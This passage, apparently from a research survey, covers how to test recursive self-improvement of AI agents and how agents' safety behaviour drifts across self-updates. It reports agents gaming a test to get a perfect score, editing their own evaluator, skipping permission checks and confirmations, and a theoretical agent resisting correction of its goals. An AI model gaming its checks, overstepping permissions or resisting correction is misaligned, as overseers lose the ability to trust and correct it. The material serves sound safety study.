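Scoring one finished agent ten times shows how noisy the test is, but checking whether the loop would produce an equally good agent again requires new runs from the start. Chen and colleagues mention MedForge-RSI, a project with configurations fixed in advance, in which the best result from a single run often failed to repeat.

The AIDE² researchers ran their whole loop twice more. Both runs also produced improvements, but with only two and four rewrites accepted, compared with seven in the first run. The outside tests covered only versions from the first run, so the evidence that the process repeats comes from the private score.

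Three successes in three runs are encouraging but leave the process's true success rate very uncertain. A process that works only 37% of the time would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time ($0.37^3 \approx 0.05$). A developer who has run the loop once can report that it produced a better agent, but should limit the claim to that run.

### The improver has become better

In an ordinary run, the agent and its improver change together, so the run can't show which of them caused a larger gain. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that both score zero. Any improver raises the first by 10 points and the second by 80, because the second is easier to fix. If an early improver works on the first agent and a later improver works on the second, the later improver seems far better, although the two are equally good. Repeating the run would repeat the mistake. Clade-metaproductivity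 has the same weakness.

A swap test separates the two. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose the same comparison under the name "paired probe" in another survey titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. It goes as follows:

1. Freeze the earlier and the later improver.
2. Give both an identical copy of the same starting agent, including its memory files. Two agents with equal scores are not a substitute, as the example above shows.
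3. Give both the same budget, and state whether it is in money, tokens or hours. An equal number of rounds is not enough if one improver calls the model more often.
4. Run each improver several times with different random seeds.
5. Score the resulting agents on held-out tasks, with a grader that played no part in the search.
6. Report the average difference, how much the runs varied and whether the later improver made the agent better at all. An improver can win the comparison by doing less damage than the other.

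*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a later improver may work well only with the agent it developed alongside, or may have had more favourable data. Testing improvers on several starting agents guards against the first problem. To address the second, *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) has every run collect its own training data, starting from the same harness and using the same tasks, seeds and request budget.

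The ignition test described earlier was a swap test from the AIDE² project. It compared version 47 with the agent that drove the original run, a human design that Weco AI developed over two years. Both worked on copies of version 47. Over three runs of 50 steps each, the average final scores were 0.780 for version 47 and 0.782 for the human-designed agent. Version 47 got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the human-designed agent after about 40. The researchers consider both differences inconclusive. The scores also come from the tasks used to select versions, and the researchers considered outside tests of every final agent too expensive.

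The test could hardly have been decisive with three runs per side. By chance alone, all three runs of a given improver would beat all three of the other one time in 20. With five runs per side, as in the Hyperagents transfer experiment, the equivalent result would occur one time in 252. If the scores of individual runs have a standard deviation twice as large as the true difference between improvers, a developer needs about 63 runs per improver for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Each run would take about four days at the pace of the original AIDE² run.

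*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that an updated improver outperformed the original. Each improved a copy of the same released system, with the same budget and protected tasks. The original added 4.9 points on average and the updated one 7.2. The updated improver's lead ranged from 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench to 3.3 on AIME. One year's AIME has only 30 questions, so a 3.3-point lead may represent a single question. The comparison covers one system and one budget, so it is better evidence for this particular update than for the method in general.

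### Improver gains are themselves growing

The strongest claim is that each new improver is better than the last by a growing margin. Suppose three successive improvers each work on a copy of the same agent and add 5, 7 and 9 points. The improvers are getting better at a steady rate, by 2 points each time. Gains of 5, 7 and 11 points would be evidence of a growing margin, because it rises from 2 points to 4.

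This is much harder to measure than a single improver gain. If $g_0$, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the average gains over $n$ independent runs each, and single runs have variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(g_1 - g_0) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}\big((g_2 - g_1) - (g_1 - g_0)\big) = \frac{6\sigma^2}{n}.$$

For the same precision, the test for growth needs three times as many runs per improver, and it has one more improver to run.

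A later improver may do better only because it has a longer memory file. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes controlling for this by having the improver revise itself twice, once with everything it has learned and once with only its earlier knowledge. The revision made with full knowledge has to beat both the other revision and the improver that produced them. Repeating the test shows whether further gains depend on what the improver learned.

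No result so far comes close to this standard. In the MetaRSI experiments, the updated improver reached a higher ceiling and levelled off later, but its gains still shrank over time. Wu and colleagues conclude that existing studies don't establish reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### How often researchers run these tests

Chen and colleagues counted how many studies report each test. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers posted up to 17 October 2026 with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, and found 173, more than half of them posted since the start of September. Removing surveys, pure theory and papers without a working loop left 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own system as recursive self-improvement.

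Of these 90 papers, 60% tested the final agent on tasks not used for selection, and 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results beyond the development tasks. 37% compared their loop with another method at a matched budget.

The largest gap in testing concerns the improver. Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, and the new method came out ahead in 22 of those. But only 4 ran a swap test, which compares an earlier and a later improver from the same start at a matched budget. Three of those favoured the later improver, and the fourth, the Self-Taught Optimizer, had mixed results across models. Another 7 studies compared a run with a changing improver to a run with a frozen one, which is not a swap test.

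The exact percentages depend on how the papers were coded. An AI assistant read each paper and proposed the codes. A person then coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's answers, and a third reader settled their 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174. Judged by the third reader's decisions, the assistant was wrong on about 19% of the items. Among the 22 studies in the corrected sample that call their system recursive self-improvement, only 45% used tasks kept out of selection and 14% tested two or more reruns. The 60% and 22% figures may therefore be too high, though the sample is small.

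The count of 4 in 26 is more reliable because a separate human coder checked the improver comparisons, but it still depends on a strict rule. When applied to older studies for comparison, the rule excluded the Hyperagents transfer experiment because it moved the task agent along with the improver, although one version moved only the improver. The census also misses similar work that doesn't use the phrase, and it records only what papers report, while the researchers may have done more.

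### A test plan for a small team

Suppose two developers have 330 tasks from past projects, each with an automatic check, and want to know whether 80 rounds of self-improvement are worth having. They could proceed like this:

1. Decide on the claim before starting. For most teams the first is enough: the final agent is better than the one they have.
2. Set aside 120 tasks for development, 60 for choosing between versions and 150 for the final test. Keep tasks from the same project together, so that near-copies don't end up on both sides. If the first and final agents disagree on a fifth of the tasks, 150 tasks give about an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 10 points.
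3. Run the loop, and record the cost and every version scored. Then score the top fifth of the versions several more times before choosing a winner. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that this costs about half as much as scoring every version so thoroughly. Repeats reduce the noise from the model's randomness, but 60 tasks remain 60 tasks however often the agent attempts them.
4. Spend the same budget on separate changes to the starting agent, none of which builds on another. Choose a winner in the same way.
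5. Only now open the final test. Run the starting agent and both winners once on each of the 150 tasks, which takes 450 attempts. Use checks that the loop never saw, or a person who doesn't know which agent did the work. To claim that gains built up, also test versions from rounds chosen in advance, such as 20, 40 and 60.
6. Compare the agents task by task, and report the uncertainty along with the difference. If the winner of the plain search does as well as the winner of the loop, use whichever is simpler to maintain.
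7. Repeat the whole loop at least twice if there is money for it. If not, describe the result as one run.
8. Run a swap test only to support a claim about the improver, with at least five runs per side.
9. Once the results of the final test have influenced any further change, treat those 150 tasks as development tasks and collect new ones before making the next claim.

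## Measuring how safe behaviour changes over generations

Tests of improvement count finished tasks, so an agent can pass all of them and still have become less safe. Suppose the shop's agent refuses in January to give a customer's address to a stranger, but hands it over in June, after 200 updates to its memory. Its task score may even rise, since it now completes a request it used to refuse.

*Safety drift* occurs when an agent's own updates make it refuse fewer harmful requests or follow its rules less often. It differs from an outside attack, in which somebody plants a false memory or a malicious tool, and from a loss of skill, in which the agent still tries to follow its rules but makes more mistakes. A gain in skill can also be mistaken for drift, because an agent that is too clumsy to carry out a harmful request looks safe until it becomes competent.

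A frozen copy of the starting agent helps to isolate the effect of the updates. Let $s_g$ be the share of a fixed set of requests that generation $g$ handles safely, and $c_g$ the share that the frozen copy handles safely when tested at the same time. The drift is then

$$D_g = c_g - s_g.$$

If a supplier changes the foundation model, both shares move and most of the change cancels out.

### Updates to weights, memory, tools and workflow

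Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the word "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. They tested agents that update their weights, memory, tools or workflow. For three of these, they compared an agent's behaviour before and after its updates:

| What changed | Agent and model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | SEAgent, on UI-TARS-7B | Unsafe computer tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
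| Memory | SE-Agent, on Qwen3-Coder-480B | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, on Qwen2.5-72B | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The figures in the first row are those given in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026).

In the memory test, the agent spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and summarized the strategies it had used. With those summaries in its context, its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 45 percentage points, but the share it carried out successfully rose by only 20 points, from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the other cases, it stopped refusing but produced nothing that the judge counted as a successful attack. Evaluations therefore need to measure refusals and harm separately.

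AFlow rewrote its workflow over 20 rounds to score better on short programming problems. The winning workflow makes three attempts and picks the best. Given a harmful request, this harmless-looking workflow tended to pick the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful.

The evidence on tools is weaker. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The agent could write a tool for the first task and reuse it in the second, which was riskier. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong. The published results don't show how often an agent without a stored tool would have failed the same tasks, so some of these failures may be ordinary insecure programming. Another test, in which agents adopted outside software containing hidden malicious code, measures resistance to attack rather than drift.

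### A memory with nothing harmful in it

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ruled out learning from harmful tasks as a cause of drift by letting agents store experience only from harmless ones, such as using a web forum or doing household chores. The models' weights never changed. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests and counted how many they carried out.

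One study tested seven models on three sets of harmful requests, with a fixed memory built in advance using Agent Workflow Memory. The share of requests carried out rose in all 21 comparisons, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. Some of these increases are small in absolute terms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from carrying out 17% of the browser requests to 23%, or six more out of 100. But chance alone is unlikely to produce 21 increases and no decreases, even if the comparisons are partly related.

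A longer prompt could also have made the models less careful. To check this, Zhao and colleagues removed the memory and lengthened the instructions by the same amount. In this test, the agents built their memory as they worked, with a system called ReasoningBank. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests carried out:

| Model | Browser: no memory / memory / longer instructions | Household: no memory / memory / longer instructions |
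|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 / 51.0 / 38.0 | 21.2 / 27.9 / 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 / 22.0 / 17.0 | 30.1 / 36.8 / 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 / 64.0 / 49.0 | 24.5 / 32.3 / 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 / 51.0 / 41.0 | 25.3 / 27.9 / 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 / 79.0 / 68.0 | 15.6 / 24.5 / 16.0 |

Longer instructions had little effect, so the content of the memory must have caused most of the rise in unsafe behaviour. Loading more entries at once also made the agents less safe, even though each entry was harmless on its own.

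Three annotators then read the cases in which the memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the memory contained either a general routine for completing tasks or an action that is safe in some settings and dangerous in others. Both kinds of memory explained how to finish a task without covering when to stop.

In some cases, however, the agent became more dangerous because it had gained skill, not because it had lost a habit of refusing. Without the memory, it had failed because it wrote its plan in the wrong format, and the memory mainly helped it to get the format right. This explains 18% to 39% of the cases in the household tests and up to 17% in the browser tests.

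### Ordinary requests that lead to unsafe habits

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ordinary pressure from a user is enough to cause drift. The agent is a personal assistant with 89 files of a fictional user's emails, appointments, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences, it does everyday tasks and may update its standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. The user wants the work to be faster, more complete or more consistent, but never asks the agent to break a rule. The researchers then switch off updating and test the agent on related tasks, all of which it can complete safely. They run the same tests on a copy that never updated itself.

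In an invented example, a user praises the assistant for putting every door code and phone number into one summary for a house-sitter. The assistant makes this its standard format, and a month later it sends the same summary to a plumber who needs only the address.

The updated agents completed more of the test tasks than the copies (47.2% against 35.7%), but they behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests, while the copies never did. The copies' score of zero mostly reflects how the researchers selected the tests. A search procedure revised each test up to five times, looking for a version on which the updated agent failed and the copy stayed safe.

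A fairer comparison includes every version of the tests that the search tried. The updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the copies failed 833 (24%). In 514 cases only the updated agent failed, and in 242 only the copy did. The updates made unsafe behaviour more common overall, but they also prevented some of it. Even this 8-point gap may be too large, since the search was revising the tests to make the updated agents fail. Many attempts also used versions of the same test, so the paper's very small p-values overstate the certainty.

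The failure rate depended on what the agent could change. In the selected tests, agents that updated their tools failed 56% of the time, compared with 39% for those that updated their standing instructions and 37% for those that updated their memory. One agent took a tool that hid sensitive details by default and rewrote it to hide them only on request.

### How a good result becomes a bad rule

One mechanism is that an agent stores a success without the rule that limited it. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that this can happen without an attacker. Consolidation can also strip the conditions from a lesson, but even an accurate record of a single event can omit them.

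Shao and colleagues observed a case in a simulated customer-service agent. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent gave a refund to a customer with an unreasonable demand, and the customer gave it a high rating. It went on to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings. In the shop's memory, the record might look like this (an invented example):

```
Situation: customer unhappy, order arrived late.
Action: issued a full refund.
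Result: rated 5 out of 5.
```

Every line of the entry is true, but it leaves out that the order was outside the return period and that the shop lost money, because the rating measured only the customer's satisfaction. Some weeks later, another customer asks when a late parcel will arrive, and the memory store retrieves this entry because its meaning is similar. The agent sees that a refund worked well for a late order and issues one that nobody asked for. The delighted customer gives the agent another 5, so the memory store now holds two entries that recommend refunds.

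Shao and colleagues also tested seven models on 40 such situations in sales, service, medicine and finance. No model gave an unsafe response without a memory, but leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in more than 60% of cases when given a misleading history. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the result shows how models respond to a misleading memory, not how often agents build one.

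Agents may also treat a past approval as general permission. Suppose the developer approves deleting one old table, and the agent notes that "the developer approves deleting old tables". Its successor then deletes the next one without asking. Das and colleagues found updates of this kind, in which a need for speed or a reusable workflow became a reason to skip confirmation.

Selection can remove safety checks even when no lesson is wrong. A check takes time and rarely changes the result, so a version without it tends to score better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, asked models to make a correct program more efficient. The original program checked permission before every protected action. A typical edit stored the result of this check, repeated it only when a version number changed, and passed every test.

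The researchers then introduced a new way to withdraw permission that left the version number unchanged. Of 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 now acted without permission, while the original program was still correct in every case. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to miss permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct, so the outcome depends a lot on which model makes the edits. The unsafe behaviour appeared when the environment changed, but the earlier edits had made it possible.

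### Does a loss of 1% per generation add up?

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a study mainly of outside attacks, list "generational accumulation" among the effects that make threats to such agents worse. A simple sum illustrates how small losses could also accumulate without an attacker. If each generation keeps 99% of its predecessor's compliance with safety rules, the share left after 50 generations is

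$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605.$$

In this calculation, about 40% of the compliance is lost, although no single generation loses more than one percentage point. This is a good argument against checking each version only against its parent. As a forecast, the calculation assumes that every generation loses the same proportion, regardless of what happened before, but most measured curves don't follow that pattern.

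The closest match is a self-training run by Shao and colleagues. They measured the safety of two small models every ten steps for 200 steps and found a gradual decline. However, the published curve is smoothed, which would hide small jumps.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) also studied self-training and found a steep fall in refusals followed by a plateau. Three small models initially refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. Their refusal rates fell 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps and levelled off at around 70% to 75% by step 500. If this early pace had continued, they would have ended near 60%.

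Such a curve could arise if some refusals are much more fragile than others. Suppose 70% of them never disappear, and each of the rest has a 0.5% chance of disappearing at every step. The share still in place after $n$ steps is

$$0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.995^{n},$$

which gives 81% after 200 steps and 72% after 500. This fits well, but a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many curves, and nobody has tested whether refusals really divide in this way.

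Memory can change behaviour faster. In the household tests by Zhao and colleagues, most of the damage appeared at the first few checks, and the rates stayed high afterwards. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B carried out about 52% of harmful requests at the start and just over 55% at the end. The paper describes this as continued decline, but if that test used the same 657 web requests as the others, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the rise is hard to distinguish from a plateau.

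The customer-service agent's behaviour was stable for 50 rounds, then became much less safe at round 60, after the refund. The test had only ten questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the logs support its timing. Its developers could have predicted little about the next ten rounds from the first 50.

### Must a closed group of agents become unsafe?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the much stronger claim that a group of agents cannot simultaneously keep improving itself, stay isolated from outside influence and remain as safe as it began. The argument has four premises.

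The paper defines a group's safety as how close its outputs are to an ideal distribution $\pi^*$, which gives every possible output the probability it ought to have by human standards. This definition is too broad, because a group that still refuses every harmful request, but always in the same words, has moved away from $\pi^*$ and so counts as less safe. The paper's main theorem includes this harmless narrowing.

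*The group gets no outside correction.* Its next state $\Theta_{t+1}$ depends only on its present state $\Theta_t$. A standard result in information theory then gives

$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t),$$

where $I$ measures how much the group's state reveals about the ideal. The group can't learn anything new about human standards. But the sign is "less than or equal to", so the result allows the group to keep everything it knew at the start. It doesn't prove that safety must fall.

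When agents train each round on a sample of their own outputs, rare behaviour can drop out of the training data. If a safe behaviour makes up one output in 1,000 and the sample has 1,000 outputs, the chance that it doesn't appear is $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$.

The paper assumes that when neither a behaviour nor anything similar appears in the sample, the behaviour's probability shrinks by at least a certain proportion. The conclusion depends on this assumption, which the paper doesn't prove. The assumption is plausible for some kinds of training, but a model may keep a behaviour it hasn't produced for a while.

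The premise of isolation deserves the most attention because a designer can choose whether it holds. A group could store frozen copies of its original agents and a fixed set of safety tests, and reject any update that fails them. This could preserve the behaviour the tests cover, even if the group received no outside information after the start. The paper's proof doesn't apply to such a group, because the proof assumes every agent retrains only on the sampled outputs. The stored tests would still miss new dangers, as the change in permissions showed.

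Outside feedback does not guarantee safety either. The customer-service agent got its ratings from simulated customers, and those ratings caused its collapse. Feedback helps only if it contains information about the rule the agent might break.

The paper's evidence doesn't settle whether isolation makes agents less safe. It describes selected, striking conversations on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, including a group that adopted an invented religion. There is no comparison group, and one conversation begins with a post by a user, so the network was not fully closed. The paper also tests two small self-improving systems, both using the model Qwen3-8B, over 20 rounds. In the one that used reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of answers to adversarial prompts rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The model was already unsafe under attack at the start, and no comparison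 group received outside correction, so the experiment can't show that isolation caused the decline. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* treats it as an open question whether a loop without human input can preserve safety.

### What the tested remedies restored

The simplest remedy is a warning in the prompt. Shao and colleagues told their agents to treat memories as references rather than rules, and told AFlow's selection step to pay attention to safety. Both helped, but most of the loss remained:

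| Remedy | Measure | Before updates | After updates | With remedy | Loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memories are "for reference only" | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| The same warning | Unsafe responses to misleading histories | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Safety warning in the selection step | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% | 24% |

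Additional safety training did little for a self-trained model, raising its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Storing refusals as well as successes is safer than storing successes alone, but it makes the agent too cautious. When Zhao and colleagues added examples of refused requests to the memory, harmful actions rose much less, even when the memory also contained harmful tasks that the agent had completed. But the agent then failed more often on harmless tasks, which a designer who measures only refusals would miss.

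For agents that change their weights, Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the loss of safe behaviour during training. They identified a "safety circuit" of fewer than 2% of the model's internal features that strongly influences whether it refuses harmful requests. Switching those features off in one model cut its refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%. They then added a training penalty for moving these features away from their values in the original model. Refusals stayed above 95%, and the models' skills improved about as much as without the penalty. A separate safety reward preserved less safety and slowed the gains in skill.

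A penalty strong enough to keep refusals above 95% led one model to refuse up to 18% of harmless requests. The paper gives the strength of the penalty as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, which makes the result harder to reproduce. Developers who use a model through a supplier's interface usually can't apply the method.

Das and colleagues instead monitored the agent's written reasoning and blocked responses that seemed likely to cause harm. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from standing instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from tools, because an agent's reasoning can be harmless even when the tool it then calls has a dangerous flaw.

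For agents that rewrite code, it helps to start each new edit from the original program and to repeat old tests under current conditions. In tasks about user consent, Zhang and colleagues found that 90.3% of programs were safe after 12 generations when every edit started from the original, compared with 33.3% when each edit built on the previous one. In another experiment, a system that relied on stored test scores kept an unsafe program in 22 of 48 runs, although its archive always contained a correct one. Updating the scores reduced that number to zero on the original tests and to 3 on new combinations of events.

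With full testing at every generation, the programs in the main experiment ended fully correct and still cost over 43% less to run than the original, not counting the cost of the tests. But testing does not prevent harm if the system keeps running a version that failed, so designers also need rules for approving new versions and rolling back faulty ones.

### A procedure for measuring drift

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that adaptation can itself change how safe an agent is, so judging single responses or actions is not enough. A team could measure drift in its own agent as follows:

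1. Write a fixed safety set before the first generation. Include harmful requests, requests that would break the agent's own rules, and harmless requests that look similar, to detect excessive caution. The improver must never see this set or its results.
2. Record whether the agent refused, tried and failed, or carried out the request. This separates drift from changes in skill. Don't merge the results into one general score. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an index that combines 12 measures of stability, but none of them is a refusal rate, and all of its results come from simulations.
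3. Keep a frozen control: the starting agent with its original harness and memory. Run it alongside every new version, with the same model, tools and graders. If both get worse, look for a change in the model or the tests. If only the new version does, its updates are the likely cause.
4. Test every generation before it does real work, not just the final one. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, some lineages ended with correct programs after running unsafe ones along the way. If the agent updates its memory after every task, test it after each small batch.
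5. Make the set large enough. With 400 requests and 97% compliance, the standard error is just under 1 point. For actions that must never happen, even 300 attempts without a failure leave room for a true failure rate of about 1%.
6. Add new tests whenever the agent's rules or surroundings change, and run the control on them too. Keep the original set so that old and new results remain comparable.
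7. When a version fails, list the updates since the last good one and retest the agent without each of them in turn. Comparing it only with the frozen control shows that the updates did harm, but not which one.
8. Limit the total change since the start as well as the change per generation. Suppose an agent begins at 100% and loses 1% each time. A rule that allows a fall of 2 points per generation would never stop it, even when compliance reaches 60%. A rule that allows 3 points in total would stop it at generation four. Always measure from the frozen control, because a baseline that moves with the agent will hide the drift.

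## Deciding what an agent may change, what stays fixed and how to undo a change

A drift test can show that the shop's agent has become less careful since January. The developers' options for responding depend on what they decided much earlier about which parts the agent could change and what records it kept.

Each of those decisions involves a trade-off. A successor that inherits more notes and code repeats less work but also inherits more mistakes. Keeping more parts fixed makes an agent's behaviour steadier but leaves it fewer ways to improve. Review gives people control but takes up their time. Suppose the shop's agent updates its memory 300 times a month and its code ten times. At four minutes per memory update and half an hour per code change, reviewing everything would take 25 hours a month, 20 of them on memory, and few teams would keep that up. *Always-On Agents* cites an audit of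 2,050 memory entries from real systems, which found that the systems had created 96% of them without the user's authorization.

It makes more sense to concentrate review on changes that are hard to notice or hard to undo.

### Who may change what

The following division suits an agent like the shop's. Each part is based on evidence, but nobody has tested the parts together.

| Part | Who may change it | Check before the change takes effect | How to undo it |
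|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and lessons | The agent | None for a handoff note; for shared lessons, a comparison with the old memory and with none | Withdraw the entry and whatever the agent derived from it |
| Prompts | The agent proposes, a person approves | Held-out tasks, the fixed safety set, and a person reading the edit | Restore the old text |
| Tools | The agent, in an isolated copy | Automatic tests; a person's approval if the tool touches money or customer data | Restore the old code, then deal with what the tool did |
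| Improver | The agent, in experiments only | A swap test against the old improver | Restore the old improver and recheck the changes the new one made |
| Selection rule | People | A trial on a finished archive | Restore the rule and reconsider versions it passed over |
| Evaluator | People; the agent may suggest tests | Old and new evaluators score the same versions | Restore it and score the affected versions again |
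| Permissions | People | A second person's approval and an expiry date | Revoke access and look through what the agent did with it |
| Weights | People | Full tests of skill and safety, with separate approval for training and for release | Restore the whole earlier model |

The last row is strict because, as Lin and colleagues point out, nobody can reverse a weight change as precisely as a text edit.

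Permissions have their own row because a good score doesn't settle whether a change is allowed. For each candidate change, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* separates an estimate of how useful it is from a condition for whether the system may adopt it. A tool that looks up customers' home addresses might well speed up refunds, but that doesn't justify letting it read the addresses. Meeting this condition shows only that the change complies with the rules people had thought to write down by then.

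There is also a statistical reason to keep some limits fixed. A classical guarantee about learning from examples is that, with enough data, a predictor that does well on the sample will very probably do almost as well on new cases of the same kind. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that a self-modifying learner keeps this guarantee if and only if there is a fixed ceiling on the capacity of the predictors it could ever reach. Capacity is roughly how many different patterns a family of predictors can fit. The paper therefore proposes accepting a change only if the new version beats the old one by a set margin on validation data and stays under a capacity cap. Any developer can use such a margin, but the capacity of a harness around a foundation model is much harder to measure, so a limit on the size of the memory or code is only a rough substitute for the cap.

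### Keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach

If an agent can edit the test that decides whether its changes survive, weakening the test may be the easiest way to raise its score. This can happen without the agent intending it, because a search that keeps whatever scores highest will keep a weakened test as readily as a better agent. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that once a safety check is part of the system that rewrites itself, the search can optimize the check along with everything else. In one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a version of the agent gamed a test for made-up outputs and got a perfect score.

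The first step is to remove the agent's permission to edit the evaluator, but an agent that can still read the hidden tests can write code that fits them. Even an agent that sees only scores learns something from each one, so REUSE reports only its decisions to the improver. The evaluator should also keep its own log of what the agent does and store it on a machine the agent can't write to, so that the agent can't change the evidence.

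The best objection to keeping an evaluator fixed is that it goes out of date. Models memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified, and the tests in the permission experiments missed a danger that arose later.

People can still revise an evaluator that the agent can't change. They can do this every few months and use tests that the agent suggests, as long as the agent can't delete or loosen the old ones. After each revision, the old and new evaluators should both score the same few versions of the agent, so that nobody mistakes a stricter test for a worse agent. Relying on people for revisions makes them a bottleneck, and it doesn't help where they have no good test. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets its reviewers evolve for such cases, but it still ties them to human decisions that the agents can't change.

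### Would an agent protect its own goals?

If an older theory is right, much of this caution may be unnecessary. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to keep its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future versions share them. On this view, a self-rewriting agent can be trusted with its own goals because it judges every change by its current goals.

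Schmidhuber argues that a Gödel machine could not switch to a "bogus" utility function that promises huge rewards for nothing. It would first have to prove that the switch is useful according to its present utility function, under which those promises are worthless. The argument is sound for that design, but it protects the goal and little else. He also notes that if the best strategy were to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible, the machine might delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

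Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. Their agent chooses an action $a_t$ at each step, and the action can also install a new policy $\pi_{t+1}$ (its rule for choosing later actions) or a new utility function $u_{t+1}$. The safe way to value an action is

$$Q_t(a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t + \gamma\, V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\right],$$

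where $u_t$ is the utility of the next outcome, $V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}$ is the value of everything after it if the agent then follows the new policy, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The subscript $t$ on $V$ means that the present utility function judges the whole future. Two small changes to the formula produce agents that fail:

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects to act later on | Result |
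|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Its present goals | The policy it will then have | Makes only harmless changes |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy | Is indifferent to changing itself, and may damage itself by accident |
| Hedonistic | The goals it will then have | Its present policy | Changes its goals so that everything counts as success |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility to the maximum regardless of what happens. The hedonistic agent submits the command, but the realistic agent doesn't, because it still judges the future by the number of games won and foresees that its future self would stop trying to win. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that change themselves only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues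 prove it even for agents that may choose any of several equally good options.

Their result doesn't rule out the realistic agent tampering with the chess program to report wins that never happened, since that changes the agent's inputs rather than its goals. A realistic agent also resists correction. If the designers want to fix a mistake in its original utility function, the agent has the same reason to prevent that change as to avoid changing the function itself.

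The result also requires an agent that always picks the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if each choice may fall short of the best by up to $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the value lost from step $t$ onwards is

$$f^t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

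The first term grows exponentially because the agent discounts the future. Great damage many steps from now barely lowers the value the agent computes today, so an agent that tolerates small losses may accept a change that causes such damage. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the most an agent can attain is 10. The possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 1 at step 45 and the full 10 by step 67. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, off by at most the same $\varepsilon$, can lose no more than $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma) = 0.2$, and this limit doesn't grow. These are worst cases for an agent with unlimited power to modify itself and nobody to correct it. A typical agent may not decline this way, but there is no guarantee that it won't.

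None of this theory fits an agent that has only a benchmark score. The Darwin Gödel Machine scores a child on today's tasks, without forecasting what its descendants will do or judging that future by the parent's goals. Using the same benchmark for every generation keeps the standard fixed, which is part of what the argument requires, but the benchmark covers only a little of what the developers want. If no task involves deleting data, an agent can drop the rule to ask before deleting without lowering its score. The search then does nothing to preserve that rule, much as the ignorant agent is indifferent to its own future policy. If the agent can also edit the evaluator, each version can set its own standard of success, which is close to the hedonistic case. The measured losses of safe behaviour are what one would expect from such a system.

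A future agent might reason well enough about its successors to protect its goals, in which case its developers might be unable to correct it.

### A coding agent that replaced its own model

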